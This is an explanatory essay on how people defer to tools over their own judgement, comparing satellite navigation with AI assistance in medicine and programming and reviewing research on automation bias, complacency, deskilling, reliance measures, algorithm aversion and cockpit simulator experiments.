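# Satellite navigation and AI assistance: the evidence on people who defer to tools over their own judgement

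## What it means to defer to a tool

Satellite navigation is software, usually on a phone or dashboard, that uses satellite signals to work out a vehicle's position, then finds a route to an address and gives directions along it. Most people call it GPS, after the American Global Positioning System. Psychologists have studied its effects on drivers and pedestrians since the 2000s. Now that doctors, programmers and many others work with artificial intelligence, writers often use those findings to predict how AI will affect its users. The accuracy of these predictions depends first on what a driver gives up to the device, and on whether a doctor or programmer gives up the same thing to AI.

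### What each tool takes over

A driver going to a dentist's across town enters the address in a phone and follows its directions. The driver no longer has to know which street the car is on or which way it points. The phone also plans the route. Before they left, drivers once consulted paper maps, and planned and memorised parts of the route, as Scientific American's *How GPS Weakens Memory* describes. The phone also supplies the turn at each junction, which a driver with a memorised route has to find by matching the plan to the road. Datta (2026), in *Whatever happened to getting lost?*, adds rerouting around traffic to the phone's jobs, which a driver with a paper map could hardly do.

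In turn-by-turn guidance, the device plans the route and gives the driver one instruction at a time. The driver still chooses the destination, drives the car and watches other traffic. The driver is also responsible for noticing when an instruction does not fit the road ahead, though nothing about the device makes anyone check. Someone who uses the same phone to study the map for a minute, picks a route and puts the phone away has left much less to the device.

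Clinical decision-support software gives medical professionals an alert, a classification or a recommendation on a case. An alert that two drugs interact badly replaces one of the many checks involved in prescribing. A label such as "low risk" on a scan replaces the doctor's own reading of the evidence, which is comparable to a driver working out where they are. A recommended treatment also replaces planning. Generative AI systems, which write text, do much of the reading as well. According to *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (2026), they can take over extracting and synthesising data, which frees physicians for complex judgement, conversation with patients and the care of people with several illnesses. Physicians must also validate what the system produces, which is difficult when they start from a finished summary because the software has already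 selected the facts.

Fixing a bug has parts that correspond to the driver's. Someone has to find the faulty code (locating), choose a repair (planning) and write the lines (the turns). An AI coding assistant that only completes the line under the cursor takes over some of the writing. An agent that searches the files, edits them and runs the tests by itself takes over all three parts. The programmer still has to describe what the program should do, and to read and test the change before accepting it.

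People can give up that last part as well. *AI Is the GPS That Made Me Forget*, a personal post, describes its writer pasting a layout bug into a chatbot before reading it properly, despite having fixed that kind of bug many times. Tangermann (2026), in *Your Coworkers Are Becoming "Meat Proxies" for AI*, reports that one developer uses the term "meat proxy" for someone who forwards AI-written text or code without reviewing it.

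### The terms

People defer to a tool when they adopt its output instead of using their own judgement, whether or not they have already formed one. A driver who suspects the ring road is quicker but follows the phone through the centre is deferring to it, and so is a visitor who does not know the way. The term does not imply blame, since the phone may well be right.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on software in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. A doctor who sees "low risk" on a scan and therefore does not open last year's scan shows the bias by skipping that check, even if the label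 is correct, so the bias can go on for months without causing a mistake.

When a tool fails, people who defer to it can make two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact because the software showed no alert. A commission error is acting on a wrong instruction despite other available information that contradicts it, as when a driver follows the phone's directions past a no-entry sign. If the phone routes a driver towards a bridge that closed an hour ago and no sign warns of the closure, the driver loses time but does not make a commission error, because no available information contradicted the phone.

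Not all researchers use these terms in the same way. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on the subject, counts failure to act on an accurate signal as an omission error, so a nurse who ignores a true alarm commits one. By Mosier's definition, that nurse has deferred too little, which is close to the opposite fault. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) describe the two errors as Mosier does.

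Complacency is reduced monitoring of a tool that usually works. A driver has become complacent if they checked the phone's first instructions against the street signs but no longer look after a hundred good trips. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* finds three elements common to most definitions: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs badly as a result. The last element makes complacency hard to study before an accident, because a driver who has stopped checking but has been lucky so far would not count as complacent under these definitions, even though the behaviour is the same.

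Complacency and automation bias are easy to confuse. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* treats them as two related causes of the misuse of automation, both centred on a lack of attention. In automation bias, a person neglects the other evidence about a case when deciding it, whereas in complacency they fail to monitor the tool itself over a stretch of time. A doctor who accepts the very first label from new software without looking further shows automation bias, but has not yet seen good results that could lead to complacency. A pilot who stops scanning the instruments during a quiet flight on autopilot is complacent even before any cue appears. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) makes roughly the same distinction for clinicians. It describes automation bias as accepting the guidance and ceasing to look for confirming evidence, and complacency as worst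 when the system has been reliable, the clinician has several tasks at once and the shift is nearly over. Either can end in an omission error, so experimenters have to record what people looked at to separate the two, rather than only count missed problems.

Cognitive offloading is using something outside the head, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work of a task. Shaastra's *Your Brain, Outsourced* (2026) traces the current account to a 2016 review by the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, who put written notes, calculators, reminders and GPS into one framework and argued that people offload because mental capacity is limited. They did not consider offloading harmful in itself. Offloading does not always involve deference. Shoppers who write their own lists have less to remember but do not adopt anyone else's judgement, whereas drivers who follow turn-by-turn guidance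 have less to remember and also adopt the tool's judgement about the route.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. A taxi driver who once knew the city, for example, may no longer be able to plan a route across it after years of following a phone. *Ontological deskilling* (2026) describes how researchers think this happens to doctors, who delegate a task, get fewer chances to repeat it and have their mistakes corrected, and move from doing the work to supervising it. Offloading is one of the causes in that account, which may be why people use the two words interchangeably. But offloading is something a person does on a particular occasion, and it doesn't always lead to deskilling, which is a lasting change in the person. Someone who uses a calculator for a tax return can usually still do long division afterwards. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah complains that the word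 deskilling covers too much, since some of the losses it describes are serious and others trivial.

To find out whether a skill has gone, one has to measure unaided performance: how well a person does the task when the tool is taken away. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, write this as a rate of drift. If Q(t) is a person's score at time t with the AI switched off, the drift between two tests is

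(Q(t₂) − Q(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁).

A radiologist who finds 80% of tumours unaided in January and 74% in July has a drift of minus one percentage point a month. Di Santi and Florida have tested this measure of drift only in a computer simulation, so it provides a definition but no evidence about real people.

Forgone learning is knowledge or skill that a person never acquires because the tool did the work that would have taught it. Medical authors call it never-skilling. A newcomer who has followed the phone since moving to a town, and after five years cannot find the station without it, never learned the way and so has not lost a skill. A test given today would not distinguish the newcomer from the taxi driver, who used to be able to navigate unaided.

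The drift formula can miss forgone learning. Suppose a trainee scores 40% unaided in January and 40% in July. The drift is zero, which Di Santi and Florida count as healthy. But if other trainees, working without AI, went from 40% to 70% in the same months, the tool has kept this one from gaining thirty points. Researchers can detect deskilling by comparing a person's score with their own earlier score, but to detect forgone learning they need a comparison with people who learned without the tool. In an experiment by the psychologist Fabio Del Missier and colleagues, which Shaastra describes, people who had learned to do map-based planning with visual aids did worse, once the aids were gone, than people who had never used them. Because the experiment compared groups, this result does not by itself show that anyone lost an ability they had before.

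Career stage may not reliably distinguish never-skilling from deskilling, although *AI In Dental Education* (2026) applies the first to trainees and the second to experienced clinicians. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) notes that a doctor with long general experience may still meet an illness whose typical pattern they hardly know. If AI handles those cases, a senior doctor misses the chance to learn, just as a student would. The same article, crediting Berzin and Topol, names a further risk, mis-skilling, in which people learn the tool's mistakes.

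### Three claims in one comparison

With these terms the popular comparison between GPS and AI comes apart into three claims:

- People accept wrong output.
- People do not learn while the tool leads.
- People lose skills they had.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. A phone might never give a wrong direction in ten years, and its owner could still know nothing about the town. An experienced radiologist might miss a tumour because the software did not mark it, yet read scans as well as ever without the software the next day. People who once did sums in their heads may have lost that skill by relying on calculators that have never made an error. Each claim can also be true of one group, such as drivers, and false of another, such as programmers.

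The three claims also need different evidence. To test whether people accept wrong output, an experimenter needs a tool that is sometimes wrong and a person who could have noticed. To test the claim about learning, the experimenter has to test people after the task, without the tool. The MIT Media Lab's study of students writing essays with ChatGPT bears on this claim. Loss of skill takes longest to establish, because the researcher has to know how good people were to begin with. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot's 2020 study of GPS users, the one most often cited in comparisons between GPS and AI, addresses loss of skill.

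Writers seldom distinguish between losing a skill, failing to learn something, and accepting a tool's wrong answer. Thomas Germain's BBC article of May 2026, which Hiru News reprinted as *How to stop AI from turning your brain to mush*, opens with "GPS ruined our sense of direction", a claim about lost skill. Germain later writes that people who rely on GPS "stop building mental maps of their surroundings", which is forgone learning, and in the same sentence that their spatial memory keeps declining, which is loss again. He also describes people who trust AI over their own thinking even when the AI is wrong. He presents all of this as one worry with one explanation, that the brain gets worse at what people outsource, but accepting a wrong answer from a chatbot does not in itself make a person worse at anything.

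The objection in Germain's article also addresses a different question. The neuropsychologist Jared Benge describes a meta-analysis that pooled 57 studies of more than 411,000 adults. He and a co-author found no evidence that technology causes "digital dementia", and technology use even seemed to go with a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is evidence against a general decline of the mind, but it doesn't show whether a driver learns the streets or a doctor notices a false alert.

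The *Shaastra* article moves just as quickly. It begins with drivers who follow a blue line instead of building a mental map, then cites Bohbot's finding of poorer spatial memory. Within two paragraphs it has reached students' essays, programmers' problem-solving and Polish doctors whose detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28% to 22% after they had worked with it. The doctors' decline may be a case of deskilling, but the drivers may never have had a mental map to lose.

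People can also mistake a change in confidence for a change in skill. Neely (2026), in *Friction is where skill lives*, summarises an essay by Melanie Challenger that compares GPS with AI-written drafts. Neely points out that one study cited in the essay found that people were less confident at writing unaided after passively copying AI text, but did not show that they wrote worse.

Even within navigation, the effects do not always occur together. According to Datta, a 2024 review of 23 studies linked GPS use to poorer knowledge of one's surroundings and a poorer sense of direction, but found no significant link to wayfinding.

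## When following a tool is sensible and when it is over-reliance

People who accept a wrong answer from a tool have not necessarily used it badly. Suppose a phone picks a good route on 98 journeys out of 100, and a driver choosing alone would pick a good one on 90. A driver who always follows the phone has two bad journeys instead of ten, yet someone who saw only those two might conclude that the driver trusts the phone too much. Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong and the user could have known better, which depends partly on how much time or effort it would have taken to check.

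### When checking pays

Checking a tool's output takes time and effort. It pays when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

where p is the tool's accuracy, d the chance that a check catches an error, L the loss from an uncaught error and c the cost of the check. Someone who never checks loses (1 − p) × L per case on average. Someone who always checks still loses (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L to the errors that slip through, and also pays c. The left side of the rule is the difference between those two losses, so it is the most that a check is worth.

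The figures in this table are invented. All three tools are right 98% of the time, and a check catches half of their errors.

| Invented figures | Car journey | Scan | Code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check | Study the map before leaving | Open last year's scan | Read the change line by line |
| Loss from an uncaught error (L) | $10 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of the check (c) | $1 | $20 | $15 |
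| Average loss the check prevents | $0.10 | $1,000 | $50 |
| Does checking pay? | No | Yes | Yes |

Accepting a tool's output without checking saves 90 cents per car journey but loses $980 per scan and $35 per code change. The tools are equally accurate, so the difference comes entirely from the cost of an error and the cost of a check. These costs can also vary within one job. At these figures, reading a code change is worthwhile only if a bug would cost more than $1,500, so a programmer might sensibly skip it for a private script but not for a payment system.

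The rule applies to each check separately. A driver who has good reason not to study the map still has to look at the road. If the phone directs the car the wrong way down a one-way street once in 10,000 turns, a glance catches nine in ten of those errors, and each missed error causes a $50,000 crash, then each glance saves $4.50 on average and takes almost no effort.

The simple rule ignores the harm that checking can do. A driver who studies the map may reject a good route. If that happens on one good route in ten and wastes $5 of time, it adds about 49 cents to the average cost of a check.

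People seldom know how likely a particular output is to be wrong. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much extra checking this causes, using AI models on six kinds of financial paperwork. When a tool gave no indication of its confidence, a reviewer had to read all of its output. When Ahuja required the models to cite their sources and state a confidence for each item, reviewers could skip the items with the highest confidence and read about 49%. The remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. But stated confidence is useful only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and on summaries of real fund documents it separated the two hardly better than chance.

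### Errors that sensible users make

As a tool becomes more accurate, each check is worth less, so people who respond sensibly will check less and miss more of the errors that remain. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, call this "normative reliance", meaning reliance that fits a rational way of deciding. Their example is software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, before a specialist decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

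Alberdi and colleagues propose two ways in which a rational specialist could miss a cancer because of the software. If the software marks most cancers, the absence of a mark is evidence that there is no cancer, so the specialist searches unmarked areas less. The marks also lead to more recalls, and a screening programme can handle only a limited number, so specialists may require stronger signs before recalling anyone for something the software didn't mark. In both cases they miss some cancers they would have caught without the software, even if they miss fewer in total.

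Alberdi and colleagues found that some specialists made more errors on some cases when using the software, although they said they mistrusted it. The researchers therefore object to "complacency" and "over-reliance" as general explanations, since both terms imply that the user is at fault before anyone has established the cause. For instance, the software's false marks take time to examine and may leave a specialist too little time to finish searching the image. An error is better evidence of bias when the user had an easy and reliable way to check the tool, as in the cockpit simulator experiments, where other instruments contradicted the faulty tool.

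Sensible behaviour by the user can also be bad for someone else. A doctor who skips a check saves time, but the patient bears most of the harm if an illness is missed. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) analyse this mathematically. Their decision-maker receives advice, chooses how much more information to gather, and then acts, always correctly weighing the benefit of information against the effort of gathering it. They ask whether the advice makes the final decision better or worse, without counting the effort it saves.

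Advice can make decisions worse on average when there are three possible states of the world, but not when there are only two, such as ill or healthy. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of a condition that treatment helps a little, a 60% chance of one that treatment makes worse and a 10% chance of a severe illness that treatment helps a lot. Without advice, the doctor runs tests before deciding. Advice can leave the doctor sure enough to skip the tests and miss information that the advice does not replace. The proof assumes an ideal reasoner, so it shows that worse decisions after advice need not come from a mental lapse, but not how often real doctors end up in this position.

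### How researchers measure reliance

In their review of 22 experiments, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. The rate of over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, and the rate of under-reliance is the share of right outputs that they reject. Because this definition of over-reliance does not depend on whether the person could have known better, the rate includes errors that nobody could have caught.

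A study that reports only how often people accept wrong advice cannot show why they accept it. Suppose two people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with a tool that is right on 80, and both accept 12 of its 20 wrong answers, a rate of 60%. The first person also accepts 60% of the right answers, and so cannot tell good advice from bad and gets 56 questions correct. The second accepts 95% of the right answers and gets 84 correct, more than the tool alone. This person is very willing to follow the tool but can tell good advice from bad to some extent. Telling both of them to trust the tool less would be poor advice, and a study can distinguish them only if it also reports how often people accept right answers.

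Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this distinction into a calculation. Let B be the average score that people achieve with an AI. Let R be the best average score they could reach by choosing correctly, case by case, between their own answer and the AI's. Let Rᵐ be the best score open to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as they did. Then

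R − B = (R − Rᵐ) + (Rᵐ − B).

The loss from relying on a tool poorly has two parts. One comes from following it too often or too seldom, and the other from following it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues measured both parts in an earlier experiment, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

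To measure either loss, researchers have to know what people would have answered alone, because someone who agrees with a tool may have reached the same answer independently. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer, show the advice and ask again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ. Its switch fraction is the share of those cases in which the person changes to the tool's answer. Two other measures separate good switches from bad. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switched when their first answer was wrong and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which they kept their first answer when it was right and the tool was wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also uses these two measures.

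For numerical estimates, researchers use weight of advice:

(final − initial) / (advice − initial).

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. The best weight depends on how accurate the person and the tool are. Suppose their errors are independent and neither tends to estimate too high or too low. The best weight is then 0.5 if their errors are equally large on average, and 0.8 if the person's typical error is twice the tool's. A weight of 0.6 would be too high in the first case and too low in the second. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that weight of advice and the switch fraction both describe how people rely on a tool,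 and that it is harder to judge whether they rely on it appropriately.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) show that whether AI advice helps can depend on the measure. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. In the final estimates, the experts' own first judgement had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. But at a clinically important threshold of 25%, the AI did slightly more harm than good. Experts abandoned 38 correct judgements after wrong advice and corrected 29 wrong ones after right advice. The researchers report a 7% rate of automation bias, which is 38 out of all 560 assessments. Many of the 560 involved no wrong advice, so the rate of accepting wrong advice was higher than 7%.

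Measures that compare a person's first answer with their final one do not work for a driver who types in an address and sets off, because that driver defers to the phone without first judging which route to take. Asking the driver to choose a route first would change the behaviour that the researcher wants to measure, because the driver would then have to think about the route.

### People also reject good advice

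Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, describe a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. They suggest that most people would shrug off their own mistake, but many would be reluctant to use a GPS again if it had made the same one.

Researchers ran five forecasting experiments to test whether people are less willing to rely on a statistical model after seeing its results. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer predicting how well business students had done. Some practised and saw their own results, some saw the model's results, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten new students. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although the model was more accurate than people in all five experiments.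 Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

Across the experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. That difference was not statistically significant in one experiment on airline passenger numbers, but it was when Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,036 people.

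Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people can rely too little on accurate advice, even when they think it comes from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave everyone the same advice of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people. The true answer was 164 pounds, so both groups would have done better to move further, though they could not know how good the advice was. In another experiment, professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

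The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst's experiments, people who had not seen the model make mistakes chose it more often than the human forecasts. The comparisons also differed. Dietvorst and colleagues mostly asked people to choose between the model's forecasts and their own, and people tend to overrate their own judgement whether the advice comes from a person or an algorithm. Logg and colleagues mostly compared advice from an algorithm with advice from other people, and the preference for algorithms weakened when one option was the participant's own estimate.

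Two 2025 reviews have since pooled the research. *AI aversion or appreciation?* covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not seem to need a personal approach (d = 0.27, about a quarter of a standard deviation). Otherwise they preferred humans, and more strongly (d = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan, coders, not the participants, rated each task on those two points. *Not all AI is created equal* finds a smaller average aversion among consumers (d = −0.21), which shrinks in more realistic studies and falls close to zero in the most recent years. These findings suggest that route planning should attract little aversion, while a diagnosis might attract more.

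These reviews measure what people prefer, and a preference for AI can be sensible or mistaken. Aversion to algorithms seems fairly easy to reduce. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts even slightly.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about what people should do with their own reasons when someone with better judgement tells them what to do or believe. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), argued that a legitimate authority's instruction replaces some of a person's own reasons for acting rather than simply adding to them. Linda Zagzebski extended this to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argued that if I have good grounds to treat someone as an authority on a question, the fact that they believe something replaces my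 other reasons for and against it. The main argument is that if the authority has a track record of being right 90% of the time and I am right 70% of the time, overruling the authority whenever my own reasons feel strong will usually make me less accurate.

Jennifer Lackey rejects the view that an authority's word should replace a person's own reasons. She argues that people who have set their own reasons aside have no way to notice when the authority has gone badly wrong. She treats an expert as an adviser whose word is evidence, often very strong evidence, to weigh with everything else one knows.

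Weighing a tool's advice makes more sense than simply deferring to it, because the tool works from limited inputs and its user often has other information. A phone may have no data on a bridge that closed an hour ago, while the driver can see the barrier. Raz's theory allows for part of this, since an instruction replaces only the reasons the authority was meant to take into account. When the tool has already used the same information more accurately, weighing its advice and deferring to it lead to almost the same decision. A driver's hunch about traffic on the ring road, for example, should count for very little against current speeds measured from thousands of cars.

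A tool's better track record is still a good reason to follow it when people weigh advice badly. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at it than they were. In every version of the experiment, people would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. Even choosing perfectly between their own answer and the AI's would have improved on that only slightly.

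## How checking stops: cockpit simulators and navigation accidents

People can weigh a tool's advice against other evidence only if they look at it. Psychologists have used flight simulators to test whether people keep checking their instruments once a computer does it for them. In these experiments the computer is sometimes wrong, and participants can see the error by glancing at the right gauge.

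### The cockpit experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each sat alone at a simple flight simulator. Their main task was to use a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with a symbol for their aircraft. They also had to watch a map and press one of two buttons whenever the aircraft passed a coloured marker. Finally, they had to watch a set of gauges and press a button whenever a reading went into the red. After ten minutes of practice, each student flew eight flights of about eight minutes. The flights contained 100 events that required a response, 22 on the map and 78 on the gauges.

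Half of the students also had an automated aid, which announced events and gave instructions in a corner of the screen. It failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six it announced nothing, so a student who relied on it would make an omission error. On the other six it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted, and anyone who obeyed made a commission error. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always right.

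On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one obeyed none, and 23% obeyed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall:

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid worked | 83.03 | 71.85 |
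| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. If they had behaved the same way however often it failed, the aid would have stopped helping them overall once it failed on about one event in five. That calculation counts all events equally, but in a real cockpit one missed engine fire would outweigh many correct responses to routine events.

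In her discussion of these results, Skitka mistakenly writes that students with the aid were 65% accurate on the six unannounced events. They missed an average of 2.44, so their accuracy was 59%. The 65% matches the share of wrong instructions they obeyed, 3.92 of six. Aviation Today, which covered the 1999 paper, also gives 65% as the rate for obeying wrong instructions, and reports that students missed 41% of events with the aid and 3% without it.

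These students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It announced 94% of events, but they guessed about 81%. They also guessed that about 82% of its instructions were right, when 94% were.

Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. Skitka's text states the opposite, but the correlations she reports are negative. These correlations do not show that doubt made students check, because students who looked at the gauges often would have caught more of the aid's mistakes and rated it lower for that reason. Students who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for watching the map and gauges also made more errors.

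Professional pilots made the same kind of error in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. On a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the engine-alert system gave a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

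Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because the questionnaire showed that the pilots knew the rule they broke. But these flights had no comparison group without the alerting system, so they do not show how many pilots would have made the mistake anyway. In a study by other researchers that did include such a group, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the state of the aircraft automatically.

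### Whether people look

Someone who obeys a computer's wrong instruction may have skipped the gauges, or may have read them and trusted the computer more. Moving the gauges next to the instruction might help people who skip them, but it would do little for people who read them and dismiss them.

Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with three written scenarios that showed people both sources, so nobody could fail to look. In the first, 70 students imagined flying an airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the story, which varied how often the computer was right (50%, 80% or 90% of the time), how often the gauges were right, and whether an airport was nearby.

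Skitka scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Because the versions treated the two sources evenly, a person with no preference would average zero. The students averaged 0.01. Most chose whichever source had the higher stated reliability. When the two were equally reliable, they leaned slightly towards the computer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

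Another 69 students imagined driving a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating, and 61 imagined running a nuclear reactor with the same kind of conflict. Their averages were −0.01 and 0.04, so these groups didn't prefer the computer either. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably obeyed wrong instructions because they had not checked the gauges, since people who were given the gauge readings used them.

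Students in the aeroplane scenario averaged zero overall, but their individual averages clustered around 0.33 and −0.33, so some tended to side with the computer and others with the gauges. In each of the three studies, students who more often sided with the computer scored slightly higher on one part of a questionnaire about wanting definite answers. The part differed each time, and Skitka tested many personality scales, so these weak correlations (about 0.26) could be due to chance.

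In the car and reactor scenarios, one source indicated that action was needed, such as stopping the car, while the other indicated that nothing was wrong. Students tended to follow the source that indicated action, whether or not it was the computer. When the computer indicated that the reactor should be shut down, students followed it in 68% of their choices. When the gauges did, students followed them in 69%. The preference for action was stronger if an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, it appeared only when the driver could stop in a safe neighbourhood.

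This preference for action may be sensible, although Skitka treats it as a bias because students sometimes acted on the less reliable source. If a gauge that is right 80% of the time indicates that a reactor is overheating, and a computer that is right 90% of the time indicates that it is not, the reactor is probably fine. Shutting it down can still be the better choice, because an unnecessary shutdown loses some hours of electricity, while a missed emergency could harm people nearby.

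Another possible explanation of the commission errors in the simulator, where students followed wrong instructions from the aid, is a preference for action. The aid's wrong instructions were always to do something, while the gauge readings generally required no action or a different one. Some students may have pressed the button because it seemed safer than doing nothing. A preference for action cannot explain the omission errors, in which students did nothing about a gauge in the red.

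The scenarios are better evidence of how people reason when they have time than of how pilots behave in real cockpits. Students read both signals, knew exactly how reliable each was and had no joystick to control. A pilot who glances at a gauge during an emergency has none of those advantages and might still discount what it shows.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something breaks, an alarm comes on and an automated aid diagnoses the fault. For most faults, the operator can check that diagnosis by opening two to four readings. Each reading is hidden until the operator clicks on it and then stays visible for only ten seconds, so the computer can record exactly which readings the operator checked.

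In earlier experiments with this kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Manzey and colleagues report that most of those who accepted it had not opened all the readings they needed to check it, while a minority had checked fully and accepted it anyway. People who had never seen the aid fail during training were more likely to skip checks.

These records support Skitka's conclusion that failing to look is the main cause of commission errors, but they also show other causes. Manzey and colleagues concluded from their two experiments that people can go wrong in three ways. They may check too little, find the contradictory reading but decide to trust the aid, or open the reading without taking in what it shows. The researchers compare the third to "looking-but-not-seeing". For example, a driver can look at a no-entry sign and fail to register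 it because they have just heard the phone's instruction to turn.

The evidence is mixed on whether people check less when an aid does more of the work. In a study that Manzey and colleagues review, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. Compared with having no aid, pilots made better decisions when either aid was right and worse decisions when it was wrong. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended actions. A study of military-style command decisions found a similar pattern. But in another experiment on the life-support task, participants whose aid made repairs automatically unless vetoed spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues compared three aids that took over progressively more of the work and found automation bias regardless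 of how much the aid did.

### Attention and other causes

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias as effects of attention. Someone doing several tasks at once cannot watch them all equally. If a tool takes over one task and usually does it well, the person pays more attention to the others. Skipping a check rarely causes harm, so the person checks less over time. When the tool does fail, the person may not be looking at the gauge that would show it, or may be looking without paying enough attention to notice the problem.

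This account explains why people can follow a tool they do not trust much. The students in the cockpit experiment thought the aid was wrong almost a fifth of the time, but they also had to track a circle and could not watch everything. The account also fits the effect of training on the life-support task, because someone who has seen the aid fail has a reason to start checking again.

In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid had no statistically significant advantage in tracking the circle over students without it. This result fits less well with the idea that the aid freed their attention for the joystick. They also reported finding the experiment just as difficult and putting in just as much effort. Perhaps the measure of tracking was too crude to detect a small improvement, or perhaps students with the aid watched the gauges less without using the spare attention for anything else.

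Researchers have also suggested social explanations. People tend to work less hard in a group than alone, and Skitka told Aviation Today that "people like to take short cuts". She and her co-authors propose that people may treat a computer as a team member who shares the responsibility, or as an authority who knows better. The link between errors and handing responsibility to the computer fits the first idea, although students answered the questions about responsibility after the flights and may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves. Pilots who suddenly receive a warning may also assume that they have missed something before they suspect the computer.

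Alberdi and colleagues also object to "over-reliance" as a general explanation because some of the causes they list do not involve relying on the tool at all. If the software correctly marks a tumour but also places many obviously false marks around it, a specialist may dismiss them all and miss the tumour. The specialist has trusted the software too little, but a count of missed cancers does not distinguish this from trusting it too much. People may also rely on a tool they distrust when a case is very uncertain and they have no better source.

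Their objection has practical consequences. A hospital that blames missed tumours on lazy searching might require specialists to record their own decision before they see the software's marks. If the real cause is lack of time, the extra step could make the problem worse. Alberdi and colleagues also cite Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who argue that busy operators may know a tool is unreliable and still choose to depend on it, to save attention for other work. Warning such operators that the tool makes mistakes would not tell them anything new.

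The cockpit experiment is still a fairly clear case of people failing to check the evidence, because students without the aid caught almost all of the same events. But the error counts alone do not show whether a student who obeyed a wrong instruction had glanced at the gauge.

### Training, prompts and a second person

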